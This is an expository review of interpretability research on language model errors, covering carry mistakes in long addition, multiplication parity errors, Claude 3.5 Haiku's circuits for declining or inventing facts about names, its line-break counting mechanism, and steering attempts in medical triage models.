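In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens in a model's activations when a carry goes wrong. They used Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba that reads and writes one digit per token, and gave it 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers, in which the carry into a column can be 0, 1 or 2. They recorded the residual stream after the last layer, just before the model wrote each digit, and stopped at the first wrong digit so that earlier mistakes could not cause later ones.

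The group's central idea is the carry potential, the value passed from the columns on the right before it is rounded down to a whole carry. If $r_j$ is the sum of the digits $j$ columns to the right, the carry potential is

$$\Phi = \frac{r_1}{10} + \frac{r_2}{100} + \frac{r_3}{1000} + \dots$$

In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits add up to 14 and the units digits to 11, so the carry potential $\Phi$ into the hundreds is $1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51$. Rounding down gives a carry of 1. The hundreds digits add up to 5, so the answer starts with 6, and the full sum is 651. The digits after the decimal point in $\Phi$ always match the remaining digits of the answer, here 51, because $\Phi$ is the sum of everything to the right of the hundreds column, with the decimal point moved.

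Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates $\Phi$ with some random error and then rounds the estimate down. They assume that the error follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. The carry is then wrong when the error pushes the estimate past a whole number. If $\delta$ is the part of $\Phi$ after the decimal point, this happens with probability

$$P(\text{error}) = Q\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma}\right) + Q\!\left(\frac{1-\delta}{\sigma}\right),$$

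where $Q(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal value is greater than $z$. The first term is the risk of carrying too little and the second the risk of carrying too much. For Qwen3-4B, the best fit was $\sigma \approx 0.05$.

| Carry potential | Predicted chance of a wrong carry |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 50% |
| 1.02 | 34% |
| 1.05 | 16% |
| 1.10 | 2% |
| 1.50 | Practically zero |
| 1.98 | 34% |

The model should therefore very rarely get the hundreds digit of 123 + 392 + 136 wrong. In 123 + 342 + 137 = 602, the carry potential is 1.02, and with the same noise the model would get the hundreds digit wrong about a third of the time, most likely by answering 502. These two sums only illustrate the formula, since the group measured the noise on much longer numbers.

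The actual errors followed this pattern. They were common when $\Phi$ was close to a whole number and rare when it was halfway between two, and the formula explained 80 per cent of the variation in the error rate. In one example, the answer should have ended in 8,899,060, but the model wrote 9,000,060, as if it had rounded up. At the fifth digit, which the group studied most closely, 93 per cent of wrong digits were off by one. The pattern did not hold at the two ends of the number.

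The fit is less impressive because the group chose $\sigma$ to match the same errors and counted only those that were off by one. The recurrence of the pattern in Qwen3-8B and Google's Gemma 3 4B, with $\sigma$ at about 0.05 and 0.07, is more convincing. With more numbers to add, the noise grew quickly, to 0.12 for four and 0.25 for five. At 0.25, even a carry potential of 1.5 leaves about a 5 per cent risk of error.

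### How the two patterns fit together

The two groups studied different models and different sums, but their results agree well. The carry potential $\Phi$ into the next column is between 0.9 and 1.0 if a column totals 9, including any carry, and between 1.0 and 1.1 if it totals 10. A close carry is therefore a column that puts $\Phi$ within 0.1 of a threshold. With $\sigma = 0.05$ and all values of $\Phi$ equally common, about 98 per cent of the formula's predicted errors would fall within this distance.

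When a model adds only two numbers, the carry is always 0 or 1, so the only real threshold is at 1. The formula also predicts errors near 0 and 2, where a column totals 0 or 19, but such errors would require a carry of −1 or 2. Bie's group found far fewer errors outside the close carries, so a model adding two numbers seems to have learned which carries are possible.

Wen's account also predicts that when a column totals 10, the risk depends on the next digit of the answer, rather than being a fixed $p$ for every close carry. The predicted risk is 42 to 50 per cent if that digit is 0 ($\Phi$ between 1.00 and 1.01), but 2 to 4 per cent if it is 9 ($\Phi$ between 1.09 and 1.10). Averaged over many sums, these risks could still look like a single $p$. A simple test would be to sort the close carries of large models by the next digit, which requires no access to their weights.

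Such a test would also help evaluate a rival explanation. Bie and colleagues report that Baeumel and colleagues attributed close carry errors in smaller models to an inability to look ahead to cascading carries. A model that looked at only one column to the right would have to guess only when the column beyond that could change the carry. Its errors would also cluster around whole values of $\Phi$, even though it made no noisy estimate. The error curve alone is therefore weak evidence for a continuous quantity inside the model.

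The activations provide better evidence. Wen and colleagues found that they form ten clusters, one for each digit the model can write, and that each cluster divides into bands by carry. Cases with the same column sum lie along a path from one cluster to the next. For example, if the digits in a column add to 1, the path runs from the cluster for 1 (no carry) through 2 (a carry of 1) to 3 (a carry of 2). Positions along the path follow $\Phi$ fairly smoothly, and most errors lie between the clusters. The group first saw this order in a two-dimensional map, which can distort distances, but found the same order when it measured distances in all 2,560 dimensions.

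### The right digit behind a wrong answer

When a model writes a wrong digit, its activations often still contain the right one. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) showed this with three-digit sums in Gemma 2 2B, in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*. On a set of sums, half of which the model got wrong, their probes could read the first digit of both the model's answer and the correct answer with more than 90 per cent accuracy. By comparing the two digits, the researchers could also predict in over 90 per cent of cases whether the model would make a mistake.

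A probe could give the right answer by doing the sum itself, since the activations also contain the numbers to be added. The three researchers tested this on an early layer, where probes could read every digit of both numbers but could not give the right answer. This makes it unlikely that the probes were adding. The researchers conclude that the later layers probably contain partial, noisy information about the answer, which the probe decodes better than the model does.

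Wen and colleagues trained similar probes on the last layer of Qwen3-4B, using balanced sets of examples.

| What the probe had to read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The digit the model writes | 98.8% |
| The last digit of the column's own sum | 98.6% |
| The carry into the column | 96.8% |
| The correct digit | 94.9% |
| The carry potential, rounded down | 92.1% |
| Whether the model is right | 82.4% |

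The column sum is easy to read with a probe even though many of the examples are errors, which suggests that the model usually adds the column correctly and then mishandles the carry. The probe for correctness does worst, as one would expect if right answers change gradually into wrong ones along a path.

The group also tried steering the model by adding different amounts of the direction from the average activation for "write 4, with a carry of 1" to the average for "write 5, with a carry of 2". A correct 4 and a correct 5, both well away from the threshold, switched to the other digit at about 0.5. A wrong 5 with a carry potential of 1.96 switched to the correct 4 at 0.1, and a wrong 4 at the threshold of 2.00 switched at 0.3. The order is as predicted, but this is weak evidence that the model uses a carry potential. The direction also leads from one output digit to another, so adding it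 just before the output would favour 5 over 4 whether or not the model uses a carry potential. Borderline answers would also be easier to switch under almost any theory.

In a more useful experiment, the group corrected the model's digits as it wrote them. One probe estimated the column sum and another the carry potential. If the model's digit did not fit the column sum with any carry within 0.1 of the estimated potential, the group replaced it with the digit the two probes implied. The corrections raised the share of correct digits from 86.26 to 89.56 per cent. They fixed about 30 per cent of the wrong digits and left 98 per cent of the right ones unchanged. The share of completely correct sums rose only from 28.1 to 32.4 per cent.

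The improvement is modest, and a probe trained to read the correct digit directly did almost as well, with 89.13 per cent. The method got 96.0 per cent of digits right when it was given the true carry and had to estimate the column sum, but only 90.5 per cent when it was given the true column sum and had to estimate the carry. The carry is therefore the main weakness, at least in what the probes can recover.

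Asking the model to try again worked less well. When Sun and colleagues used a probe to flag wrong steps in word problems and told Gemma to redo them, it corrected at most 11.8 per cent of them. In Wen's tests, a similar method reduced the share of correct digits to 79.9 per cent. A wrong digit already in the text may continue to influence the model through its attention heads.

### A small transformer that looks two columns ahead

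In small networks, researchers can find the rule the network uses to carry digits. In *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with three attention heads to add two five-digit numbers. Training covered only about 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible sums, so the network could not have memorised the answers. Like a large model, it had to write the leftmost digit first.

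For a typical digit of the answer, each head deals with one column:

1. One head adds the two digits in the column itself and keeps the last digit of the result.
2. Another checks the next column to the right, which can add up to 10 or more, to exactly 9, or to less.
3. The last checks whether the column two places to the right adds up to 10 or more.

The MLP then combines the three results, adding a carry if the next column makes one, or if that column adds up to 9 and the one after it makes a carry. Quirke and Barez did not directly test how the MLP does this. Ablation confirmed that the first of the three heads matters most. Removing it raised the loss on sums that need no carrying from 0.05 to 3.7, while removing either of the others raised it only to 0.08.

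This rule works for 45 + 55. The tens add up to 9 and the units to 10, so the network puts a 1 in the hundreds place. The rule fails for 445 + 555. The network uses only the hundreds and tens to work out the thousands digit. Both add up to 9, so neither produces a carry by itself, and the rule misses the carry from the units. It therefore gives 0000 instead of 1000. As the analysis predicted, the network performed poorly on such cascading carries. A second network with different random starting weights had the same weakness.

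The rule is equivalent to calculating the carry potential $\Phi$ from only the two nearest columns and rounding down. For 445 + 555, the full potential into the thousands is exactly 1, but the two nearest columns give $0.9 + 0.09 = 0.99$, which rounds down to 0. Because leaving out columns can only lower the total, this network should miss carries but never add false ones. Qwen3-4B makes both errors, which fits a noisy estimate better than a strict two-column limit.

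Wen and colleagues linked the two routes more directly by examining small addition transformers from later work by Quirke and others. One that had not finished training made errors near whole values of $\Phi$, much as the large models did, and similar paths joined its clusters. In the fully trained version, the clusters were more separate. Blurred carrying may therefore be a stage of learning that large models, which have much else to learn, have not got past.

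Circuits that nobody trained can also have a limited view to the right. In *Don't Train It, Write It*, Rivadeneira Quintero (2026) had an AI agent design weights for addition and insert them into two small Qwen models. In all ten attempts, the models then solved every test sum of up to 30 digits, although the agent could run them only on numbers of up to 12 digits. But the agent reported that five to eight consecutive columns that each add up to 9 can cause an error. A run of five such columns starts at a given column in only one random sum in 100,000, so a test on random numbers would easily miss the problem.

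However, long cascades are not always the hardest sums for language models. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) compared specially built sets of sums with up to six digits. At three stages of a model's training, accuracy was highest when a carry ran through every column (96.8 to 100 per cent). It was lowest for sums that looked as if they would produce a long run of carries but did not (65.6 to 73.8 per cent). The long cascades may have been easy because they all look alike. The misleading sums may have been hard because they contain columns that fall just short of a carry, which would fit both Bie's and Wen's results.

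If looking ahead is the problem, a model should do much better when it can work from right to left. Mohsenvand tested this with Qwen3.5-0.8B, which could not solve any of the test sums by itself, even the ten-digit ones. After extra training, the model saw a picture of one column at a time, with the carry written above the two digits, and gave the total. A conventional program wrote down the result and moved on to the next column. There are only 242 possible pictures, and the model got all of them right. Mohsenvand proved that the model and program together must therefore add numbers of any length correctly, provided the program works as intended. Even a very small model can evidently add one column without difficulty once it no longer has to estimate the carry.

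### What modular addition got right

None of this explains how a large model adds the digits. Several groups have looked for the circuits responsible, mostly using numbers short enough for the model to answer in one step.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin and colleagues (2025) concluded that language models, mainly from the Llama family, do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". Bie and colleagues summarise the finding this way: a sum activates several independent, flawed mechanisms that each make the right answer more likely. For example, one mechanism might favour answers in the right range, and another might favour answers with the right last digit. The individual mechanisms don't have to be reliable as long as their mistakes differ.

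Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, described a more orderly procedure. They found that models represent a number $a$ as a point on a helix, the shape of a coiled spring:

$$\left(a,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\right).$$

The first coordinate gives the size of the number, and the other two place it on a circle that repeats every $T$ numbers. With $T = 10$, numbers with the same last digit are at the same point on the circle. To add two numbers, the model combines their helices into the helix of the sum. Interventions showed that the model uses these representations.

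Anthropic's study of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku, also from 2025, found that the model adds using two parallel paths. For 36 + 59, one path estimates the size of the answer, while the other works out that 6 + 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95. If the estimate came out at 89, such a system would tend to answer 85, the nearest number ending in 5, and the tens digit would be one too low. This resembles what Wen's group found in longer sums, where the model usually gets the column sum right but estimates the carry only roughly.

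These three accounts are largely compatible. The circles of the helix could provide the exact last digit and its straight line the rough size, and the neurons that read them could look like a collection of separate rules. But the studies used different models and methods, so this combination is only a plausible reading. In some cases, researchers have also located the parts of the model involved. For sums of three numbers in Llama 3 8B, *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) describes a circuit in which attention heads in layers 15 and 16 transfer information, followed by MLPs in later layers. Similarly, in Qwen3-4B, information about the carry appears in the output of the attention heads before it appears in that of the MLPs.

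Nanda's group found that a toy network trained on modular addition places numbers on several circles at once. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) points out that general-purpose language models do the same even for ordinary addition, so the finding is not peculiar to a task in which numbers wrap around. The probes in Gemma 2 2B support this, since one that read a digit only from an angle in a plane did about as well as a much more flexible one.

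The toy model was a poorer guide to which circles a large model uses. The toy networks' frequencies depended on their random starting weights, while language models use periods that suit decimal numbers. Feucht and colleagues (2026), whose work the same essay describes, report that Llama 3.1 8B uses the same base-10 mechanism even to work out which month comes six months after August. Someone who generalised from the toy model would have expected a circle with 12 positions.

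A circle also does not fully describe how the model represents digits. On a circle, 9 is next to 0, but in the last layer of Qwen3-4B the clusters for 9 and 0 are far apart. Wen and colleagues suggest that this distance makes the model less likely to output one in place of the other. Modular addition has no carries, so the toy networks could not have shown that large models fail most often at carries.

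### Multiplication errors follow another pattern

Long multiplication also ends with adding columns, so the carry potential might explain its errors too. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested this in October with five small models and 16,991 products, from one-digit numbers up to three-digit times four-digit numbers.

The explanation failed for products of two-digit numbers in Qwen3.5-2B, where the best version of Wen's formula had an $R^2$ of −1.74 and so predicted the error rates worse than a simple average would have. Carries still mattered, since accuracy generally fell as the number of columns with a carry rose. But the carry potential varies much more in multiplication, reaching 17 for 99 × 99, whereas it always stays below 3 when adding three numbers. The model also has to work out several intermediate products, and errors in these may hide any pattern from the carries.

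When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit of a product wrong, it replaced an even digit with another even one or an odd digit with another odd one in 92.7 per cent of 3,542 errors, compared with about 44 per cent expected by chance. In the highest columns of the largest products, most errors were off by one, as in addition, but there were few examples.

| Model | Wrong tens digits that were rightly even or odd | Correct products |
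|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 92.7% | 56.4% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 69.5% | 60.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 67.9% | 50.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 45.2% | 25.0% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 44.0% | 28.8% |

Bolton and colleagues suggest that the Qwen models represent whether a digit is even or odd more reliably than the digit itself, which would fit the idea that models store numbers as waves with different periods. This is plausible because the remainders of two factors after division by 20 determine whether the tens digit of their product is even or odd. A model could therefore get this from waves that repeat every 20 numbers, without computing the full product. Gemma and Llama don't show the pattern, perhaps because they multiply differently or because they fail too often for any pattern to show. So far the group has examined only the models' answers, and it proposes activation patching and probes as the next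 step.

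## Claude 3.5 Haiku: invented facts and misjudged line lengths

Anthropic's interpretability team has worked both from failure to mechanism and from mechanism to failure in one small commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The 2025 study that found the model's two addition paths also looked for the cause of its invented facts. In a later study, the team worked out how the model breaks lines of text at a fixed width, which it does well, and then used that mechanism to make it fail.

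### Attribution graphs

Both studies relied on attribution graphs, diagrams of the steps that lead from one prompt to one predicted token. Because single neurons often have several unrelated meanings, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) builds these graphs from a replacement model, in which a second network replaces the MLPs. This network resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it is trained to predict the MLPs' outputs instead of reconstructing its own input. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones. The version for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at each token.

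For a particular prompt, the total input to a feature $t$ is a plain sum over the earlier parts of the graph:

$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\,w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of an earlier feature $s$ and $w_{s\to t}$ is the weight of its connection to $t$. Each term becomes an arrow in the graph. The researchers then remove the least influential parts, which typically leaves a tenth of the features and other nodes and about 80 per cent of the explained behaviour.

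The method leaves out much of how attention works. To get a plain sum, the researchers copy the attention patterns from the original model and hold them fixed, so the graph shows what information the attention heads moved but not why they attended where they did. One test prompt mentions "Aunt Sally" and ends with a second "Aunt". The graph shows that the model predicts "Sally" because the name appeared earlier, but not how an induction head found it.

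The features also reproduce the MLPs imperfectly, with an error of 21.7 per cent for Haiku. The graph includes this error as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. The group tested a replacement model for a smaller, 18-layer network without such corrections, using prompts that the original network got right without being very confident. The replacement model chose the same next token as the original only half the time.

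An attribution graph therefore provides hypotheses, which researchers have to test by changing features in the original model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) report in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published cases come from that quarter.

### Declining by default

Haiku completes the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". It has no information about anyone of that name, but a sport is the most likely continuation, so a text predictor should guess one. When a user asks the same thing in a chat, Haiku apologises and replies that it has no record of such a person. Developers train chat models to respond this way, so Lindsey and colleagues looked for the circuit that suppresses the guess.

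In the graph for the start of the apology, features related to sport push the model towards naming a sport, while a group of "can't answer" features pushes it more strongly towards apologising. The "can't answer" features get their input directly from features that are active in any conversation between a user and the assistant, so the model declines by default. A second group, the "unknown name" features, adds to the effect. A general feature for first names activates this group, so the model also treats names as unfamiliar by default.

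Something must switch the default off when the model knows the answer. To find it, the group asked which sport Michael Jordan plays. A graph normally shows only active features and omits suppressed ones, so the group compared the two prompts and included every feature that was active in at least one. The "can't answer" features were weak or inactive for Jordan, because features connected with him activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which inhibit the "can't answer" ones.

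The circuit may also explain a real error. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku gave the title of a famous paper on image recognition that Karpathy did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, it declined. Several "known answer" features were active for Karpathy, though less so than for Jordan, and none were active for Batson. On this account, Karpathy's name is familiar enough to turn off the default refusal even though the model cannot recall a paper, so it guesses one that someone who works on deep learning might plausibly have written.

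Lindsey and colleagues tested the account by changing features in Haiku itself.

| Question | Usual answer | Change | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | Declines | Activate "known answer" features | A seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Jordan's sport | Basketball | Suppress "known answer" features | Sometimes "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
| Jordan's sport | Basketball | Activate "unknown name" features | No refusal |
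| A paper by Batson | Declines | Activate "known answer" features | An invented answer |
| A paper by Karpathy | The wrong paper | Strongly suppress "known answer" features | Declines |

Four of the five results fit the account, but in the third it predicts a refusal that did not occur. The changes also had to be large compared with the features' normal activations, so the group concludes that it has found only part of the mechanism. The Karpathy case is a single example of a natural invention, so it is unknown how many of Haiku's other inventions arise this way.

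### The same features in Gemma

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar features in smaller models with public weights, mainly Google's Gemma 2 2B. They asked it about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. Using sparse autoencoders, they then scored each feature by

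$$s = f_{\text{known}} - f_{\text{unknown}},$$

the share of known entities that activate it minus the share of unknown ones. Reversing the sign gives the score for "unknown" features. The group picked the features whose lowest score across the four categories was highest, so each had to work for all of them. The best "unknown" feature responded to "Michael Joordan", to a film called "20 Angry Men" and to a Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine".

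On 100 questions about unknown entities, the chat version of the model normally refused some and invented answers to others. Boosting the "unknown" feature raised refusals to almost 100 per cent, while boosting the "known" feature lowered them slightly. These interventions were extreme, since the added vector was about twice as long as the residual stream. In a gentler test, which gives better evidence, the group altered the weights so that no layer could write in the "unknown" direction, and refusals dropped sharply. The effects in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B were similar but weaker.

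The autoencoders were trained on the base version of Gemma, which had no chat training, but their features controlled refusals in the chat version. The base model evidently already distinguished familiar from unfamiliar names, and chat training seems to have connected this distinction to refusing. That would also explain why Haiku guesses a sport for Batkin in plain text but not in a conversation.

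### Recognising a name and recalling a fact

In the Karpathy case, the model recognises a name but fails to recall a fact. The Jordan experiment is nearly the reverse, since Haiku can recall Jordan's sport but sometimes doesn't give it when recognition is suppressed. Together, the two cases resemble the double dissociations that neuropsychologists look for, though the researchers had to produce the Jordan case artificially. The simplest reading is that one part of the model estimates whether the model is likely to have the answer and another part retrieves it. Lindsey and colleagues suggest this but leave open how the first part makes its estimate, which may be only a guess based on how familiar the name is.

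The forum post *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, which repeated the Gemma experiments in other languages, gives further evidence that the steps are separate. In Arabic, the model confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai. Steering with the recognition features still worked, so recognition does not seem to depend on the model getting the fact right.

But recognizing a name affects the lookup itself as well as the decision to answer. In Gemma, some attention heads in later layers fetch facts from the last token of a name, and they attend more to that token when the name is familiar. Ferrando and colleagues found that boosting the "unknown" feature reduced this attention even for well-known names, and boosting the "known" feature increased it.

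Several studies from 2026 bear on this account, though most did not look for the same circuit. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) compared what real and invented names add to the activations of Phi-2, a small language model from Microsoft. Late in the model, "Tesla" had added associations with alternating current and "Curie" with radioactivity, while invented names had added only fragments of themselves. But the model was about equally confident in both cases. Its uncertainty about the height of Mount Cook, which exists, was an entropy of 2.14, compared with 2.36 for Mount Silverhorn, which does not. A model's confidence in its next word is therefore a poor guide to whether it has recalled anything, so a separate signal for familiarity would be useful.

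*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) found that language models can often recognise a correct answer that they fail to produce. This is recognition of answers rather than names, but it also shows that a model can store a fact and still fail to recall it.

Recognition itself can also fail. In *When the Text Is Silent* (November 2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to recognise a specific person behind 14 to 20 per cent of made-up names. If these models work like Haiku, this error should lead them to invent facts about people who don't exist. The study measured only their answers, so it cannot show whether they share Haiku's circuit.

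Not every model declines by default. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) asked a panel of models about people and projects of varying fame. Some often refused when a name was obscure, while others always wrote a confident biography. Haiku's default probably comes from its particular chat training, so an explanation based on that default will not fit models that lack it.

### Counting characters on a curve

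Many documents, such as old emails and court rulings, have lines of limited width. To continue one, a model has to predict where each line ends, but it receives only tokens, not their lengths. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a text with at most 50 characters per line. The current line has 42 characters and ends with "also called". The word "tin" would fit, bringing the line to 46 characters, but "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model should start a new line first.

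The researchers wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and tested Haiku on it. By the third line, the model predicted line breaks in the right places with high probability. They first looked for the mechanism using only probes and patching, but made little progress because they did not know which quantities to look for. They found these quantities in an attribution graph for the aluminum prompt: the number of characters so far, the width of the previous line, the number of characters remaining and the next word.

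To see how the model stores the character count, the group averaged the residual stream over all tokens with the same count, for each count from 1 to 150. These 150 averages lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95 per cent of their variation. Ten features each cover part of the curve. For example, one is active at roughly 35 to 55 characters and the next at 45 to 65. The ranges are wider at higher counts.

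A curve is a good compromise between a straight line and a separate direction for every count. On a straight line, the model would need either very large values for high counts or gaps too small to tell neighbouring counts apart. Separate directions would use up 150 dimensions. A curve that bends back and forth through a few dimensions keeps the counts distinguishable but causes slight interference, as in the toy model of superposition. The group reproduced the pattern in a simulation of 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere, in which each point attracted its near neighbours and repelled all others.

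The model does use this curve. Removing the six dimensions from one early layer had a large effect on predictions only where the next token was a line break. The group also changed the apparent count in the aluminum prompt from 42 to other values $c$:

$$\tilde h = h - \mu_{42} + \mu_c,$$

where $\mu_c$ is the average activation at count $c$. Making this change within the six dimensions was enough to alter whether the model broke the line.

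The count comes from several attention heads that each make a rough estimate. A head first attends to the last line break, which serves as an attention sink. After a certain number of tokens, its attention spreads to the words after the break. The spread reflects roughly how many tokens the line contains, which the head converts into characters at about four per token, with a correction for long or short tokens. One head, for instance, signals 5 to 20 characters while it attends to the line break, and about 40 once it no longer does. Five such heads in the first layer together predict the true count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and eleven heads in the first two layers reach 0.97.

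### Comparing the count with the line width

The token for each line break stores the width of the line it ends, on a similar curve. Certain attention heads, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, compare this width with the current count. Their weights rotate one curve against the other, so that a count matches a slightly larger width. If both curves were simple circles, with an angle of $\theta$ per character, the match between the count $i$ and the width $k$ would be

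$$q_i^\top k_k = \cos\big(\theta(k - i - \varepsilon)\big),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the size of the shift in characters. The match is best when exactly $\varepsilon$ characters remain, whatever the width of the line. With both numbers on a straight line, the head could only compute something like $i \times k$, which keeps growing and has no peak near the end of the line. The small networks that learned modular addition used the same trick of turning a sum or difference into a rotation.

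The weights support this account. Before the rotation, the directions for counts and widths are weakly aligned, with a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. In a boundary head, the similarity rises to almost 1 for widths slightly above the count. A random head in the same layer shows almost no such structure.

The output of a single boundary head is ambiguous. For example, one head gives similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters left. The model therefore combines several heads with different shifts. Each responds most precisely over different distances, and together they cover the whole range.

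Late in the model, the remaining space and the length of the likely next word are represented in nearly perpendicular directions. This arrangement lets a flat boundary separate cases where the word fits from cases where it is too long and the model has to break the line. Gurnee and colleagues applied the boundary to real text and got a score of 0.91 for predicting line breaks, where guessing would give 0.5 and perfect prediction 1. Some errors occur because the model predicts the wrong next word.

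*Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* repeated the set-up on other models with public weights and also found features that each respond to a limited range of positions. Larger models were not always better at the task. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) trained another model to arrange its character counts along an idealised helix. Its line breaks were off by 7.3 characters on average, compared with 4.6 for a version trained directly on breaking lines. Over the full range of counts, the more accurate version fit the curve less well ($R^2$ of 0.19 against 0.34), so the neatness of the curve is evidently not what limits performance.

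### An illusion for a language model

If the heads measure a line from the last line break, counting from anything else should make the count wrong. Gurnee and colleagues looked for other starting points by examining the counting heads in other kinds of text. In listings of code changes, some of these heads attend to the characters "@@", which mark the beginning of a passage, instead of the previous line break. Counting from "@@" makes sense in a listing but not in ordinary prose.

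The group put "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the line lengths. As predicted, the heads now attended to "@@" as well as to the line break, and the insertion disrupted the model's prediction of a new line.

To test whether any odd characters would have this effect, the researchers inserted 180 different two-character sequences at the same places, half of which repeated a single character. In the original prompt, the model gave a line break a probability of 0.79. Most sequences changed this probability only moderately, and a line break usually remained the top prediction. Repeated characters disrupted the prediction no more than mixed ones. A few sequences disrupted it substantially, and most of these, like "@@", are common in code or serve as separators. The sequences that changed the probability most also tended to draw more of the counting heads' attention.

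The error also appeared when the group asked Haiku directly which of two pieces of text was shorter. With "@@" inserted in one of them, the model answered wrongly, regardless of the order of the options. But when the part *after* "@@" was longer than the other text, it correctly chose the other text. This is what we would expect if the model measures only from "@@" onwards, and general confusion about strange characters would not explain it.

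The experiment is limited because all 180 insertions went into a single prompt and only "@@" was chosen based on the mechanism. The researchers found the other disruptive sequences by trying them. The account also doesn't predict how much the probability of a line break should fall, only which characters should be disruptive.

### Which explanation is better supported

The line-breaking study made the riskier prediction. Nothing in Haiku's normal behaviour suggests that two "@" signs in a sentence about chemistry would affect where a line ends. The prediction could easily have failed, for example if other heads had compensated for the ones the signs disrupted. Lindsey's group also took a risk when it looked for "known answer" features in the Karpathy prompt, which might have been inactive. But it was explaining an error it had already seen, and its interventions were strong, so the successful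 ones are less surprising.

Gurnee and colleagues also explain more of their chosen behaviour. They trace it from the lengths of single tokens to the final decision and test the main steps with experiments. Gaps remain, such as how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines and what it does when the next word has more than one token. The account of invented facts covers one switch in a much longer process. It does not explain how a name becomes familiar or why the model named that particular paper for Karpathy, and it barely covers false statements about familiar subjects.

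The difference is partly due to the tasks. Haiku breaks lines reliably, and researchers can change the line width or the next word and know the right answer. Invented facts are more varied and matter far more to users, but researchers have no comparable way to vary how familiar a name is to the model.

The known-entity account could still be put to a test as demanding as the illusion. Researchers could measure the recognition features on a large set of new names and predict in advance which names the model will invent facts about. Ferrando and colleagues came close to this with another feature in an earlier Gemma chat model, which responds to text about undisclosed or uncertain information. On new questions that the model did not refuse, the feature's activation just before the answer separated wrong from right answers with a score of 0.73. That is better than the 0.5 expected from guessing,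 but the feature is too unreliable to predict which answers the model will invent.

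## Failures that were located but hard to repair

Researchers hope that finding the cause of an error will let them repair it. When models drifted while repeating a word, correcting one neuron stopped the drift in the published examples. In long addition, probes could correct only about 30 per cent of the wrong digits. In some other studies, researchers could read the right answer from a model's activations but could not get the model to give it. In others, they prevented an error without finding its cause.

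### Missed medical hazards

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested four ways of correcting dangerous mistakes in medical triage, the task of deciding how urgently a patient needs help. A model had to detect whether a message about a patient contained a hazard that required action. A doctor wrote 200 of the 400 messages, and 132 of those 200 described hazards, such as a severe allergic reaction. The other 200 came from real patients on Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people with low incomes, and only 12 of those messages contained a hazard. Three doctors judged every message.

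Qwen 2.5 7B, a general-purpose model from Alibaba, flagged 65 of the 144 hazards (45 per cent). Steerling-8B flagged 51 (35 per cent). Guide Labs designed Steerling for inspection. It has a layer of 33,732 named medical concepts, and a researcher can directly change the strength of each one.

A probe trained on Qwen's activations seemed to do much better. Across all pairs of one hazard and one harmless message, it scored the hazard higher 98.2 per cent of the time (this percentage is called the AUROC). Basu and colleagues compare this with the 45 per cent of hazards that Qwen flagged, and report a gap of 53 percentage points between the model's internal knowledge and its behaviour.

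They then tried to close the gap. In Steerling, they changed the 20 concepts most associated with each kind of hazard. In Qwen, they trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 14 and raised the 20 features most associated with hazards. They also computed the average difference between Qwen's activations on flagged and missed hazards, and added this direction to the residual stream at layer 22 or 23. The study counts the two layers as separate methods and calls the layer 22 version activation patching, but both are forms of steering.

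| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Flagged hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling: hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling: random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen: autoencoder features raised | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: direction added at layer 22, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Qwen: direction added at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
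| Qwen: direction added at layer 23, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: direction added at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
| Qwen: random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Qwen: random direction, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |

The Steerling figures cover only the messages the doctor wrote. Turning off hazard concepts should have made Steerling miss more hazards, but it corrected some misses, and turning off random concepts did about as well. The corrections therefore seem to come from disturbing the model in general.

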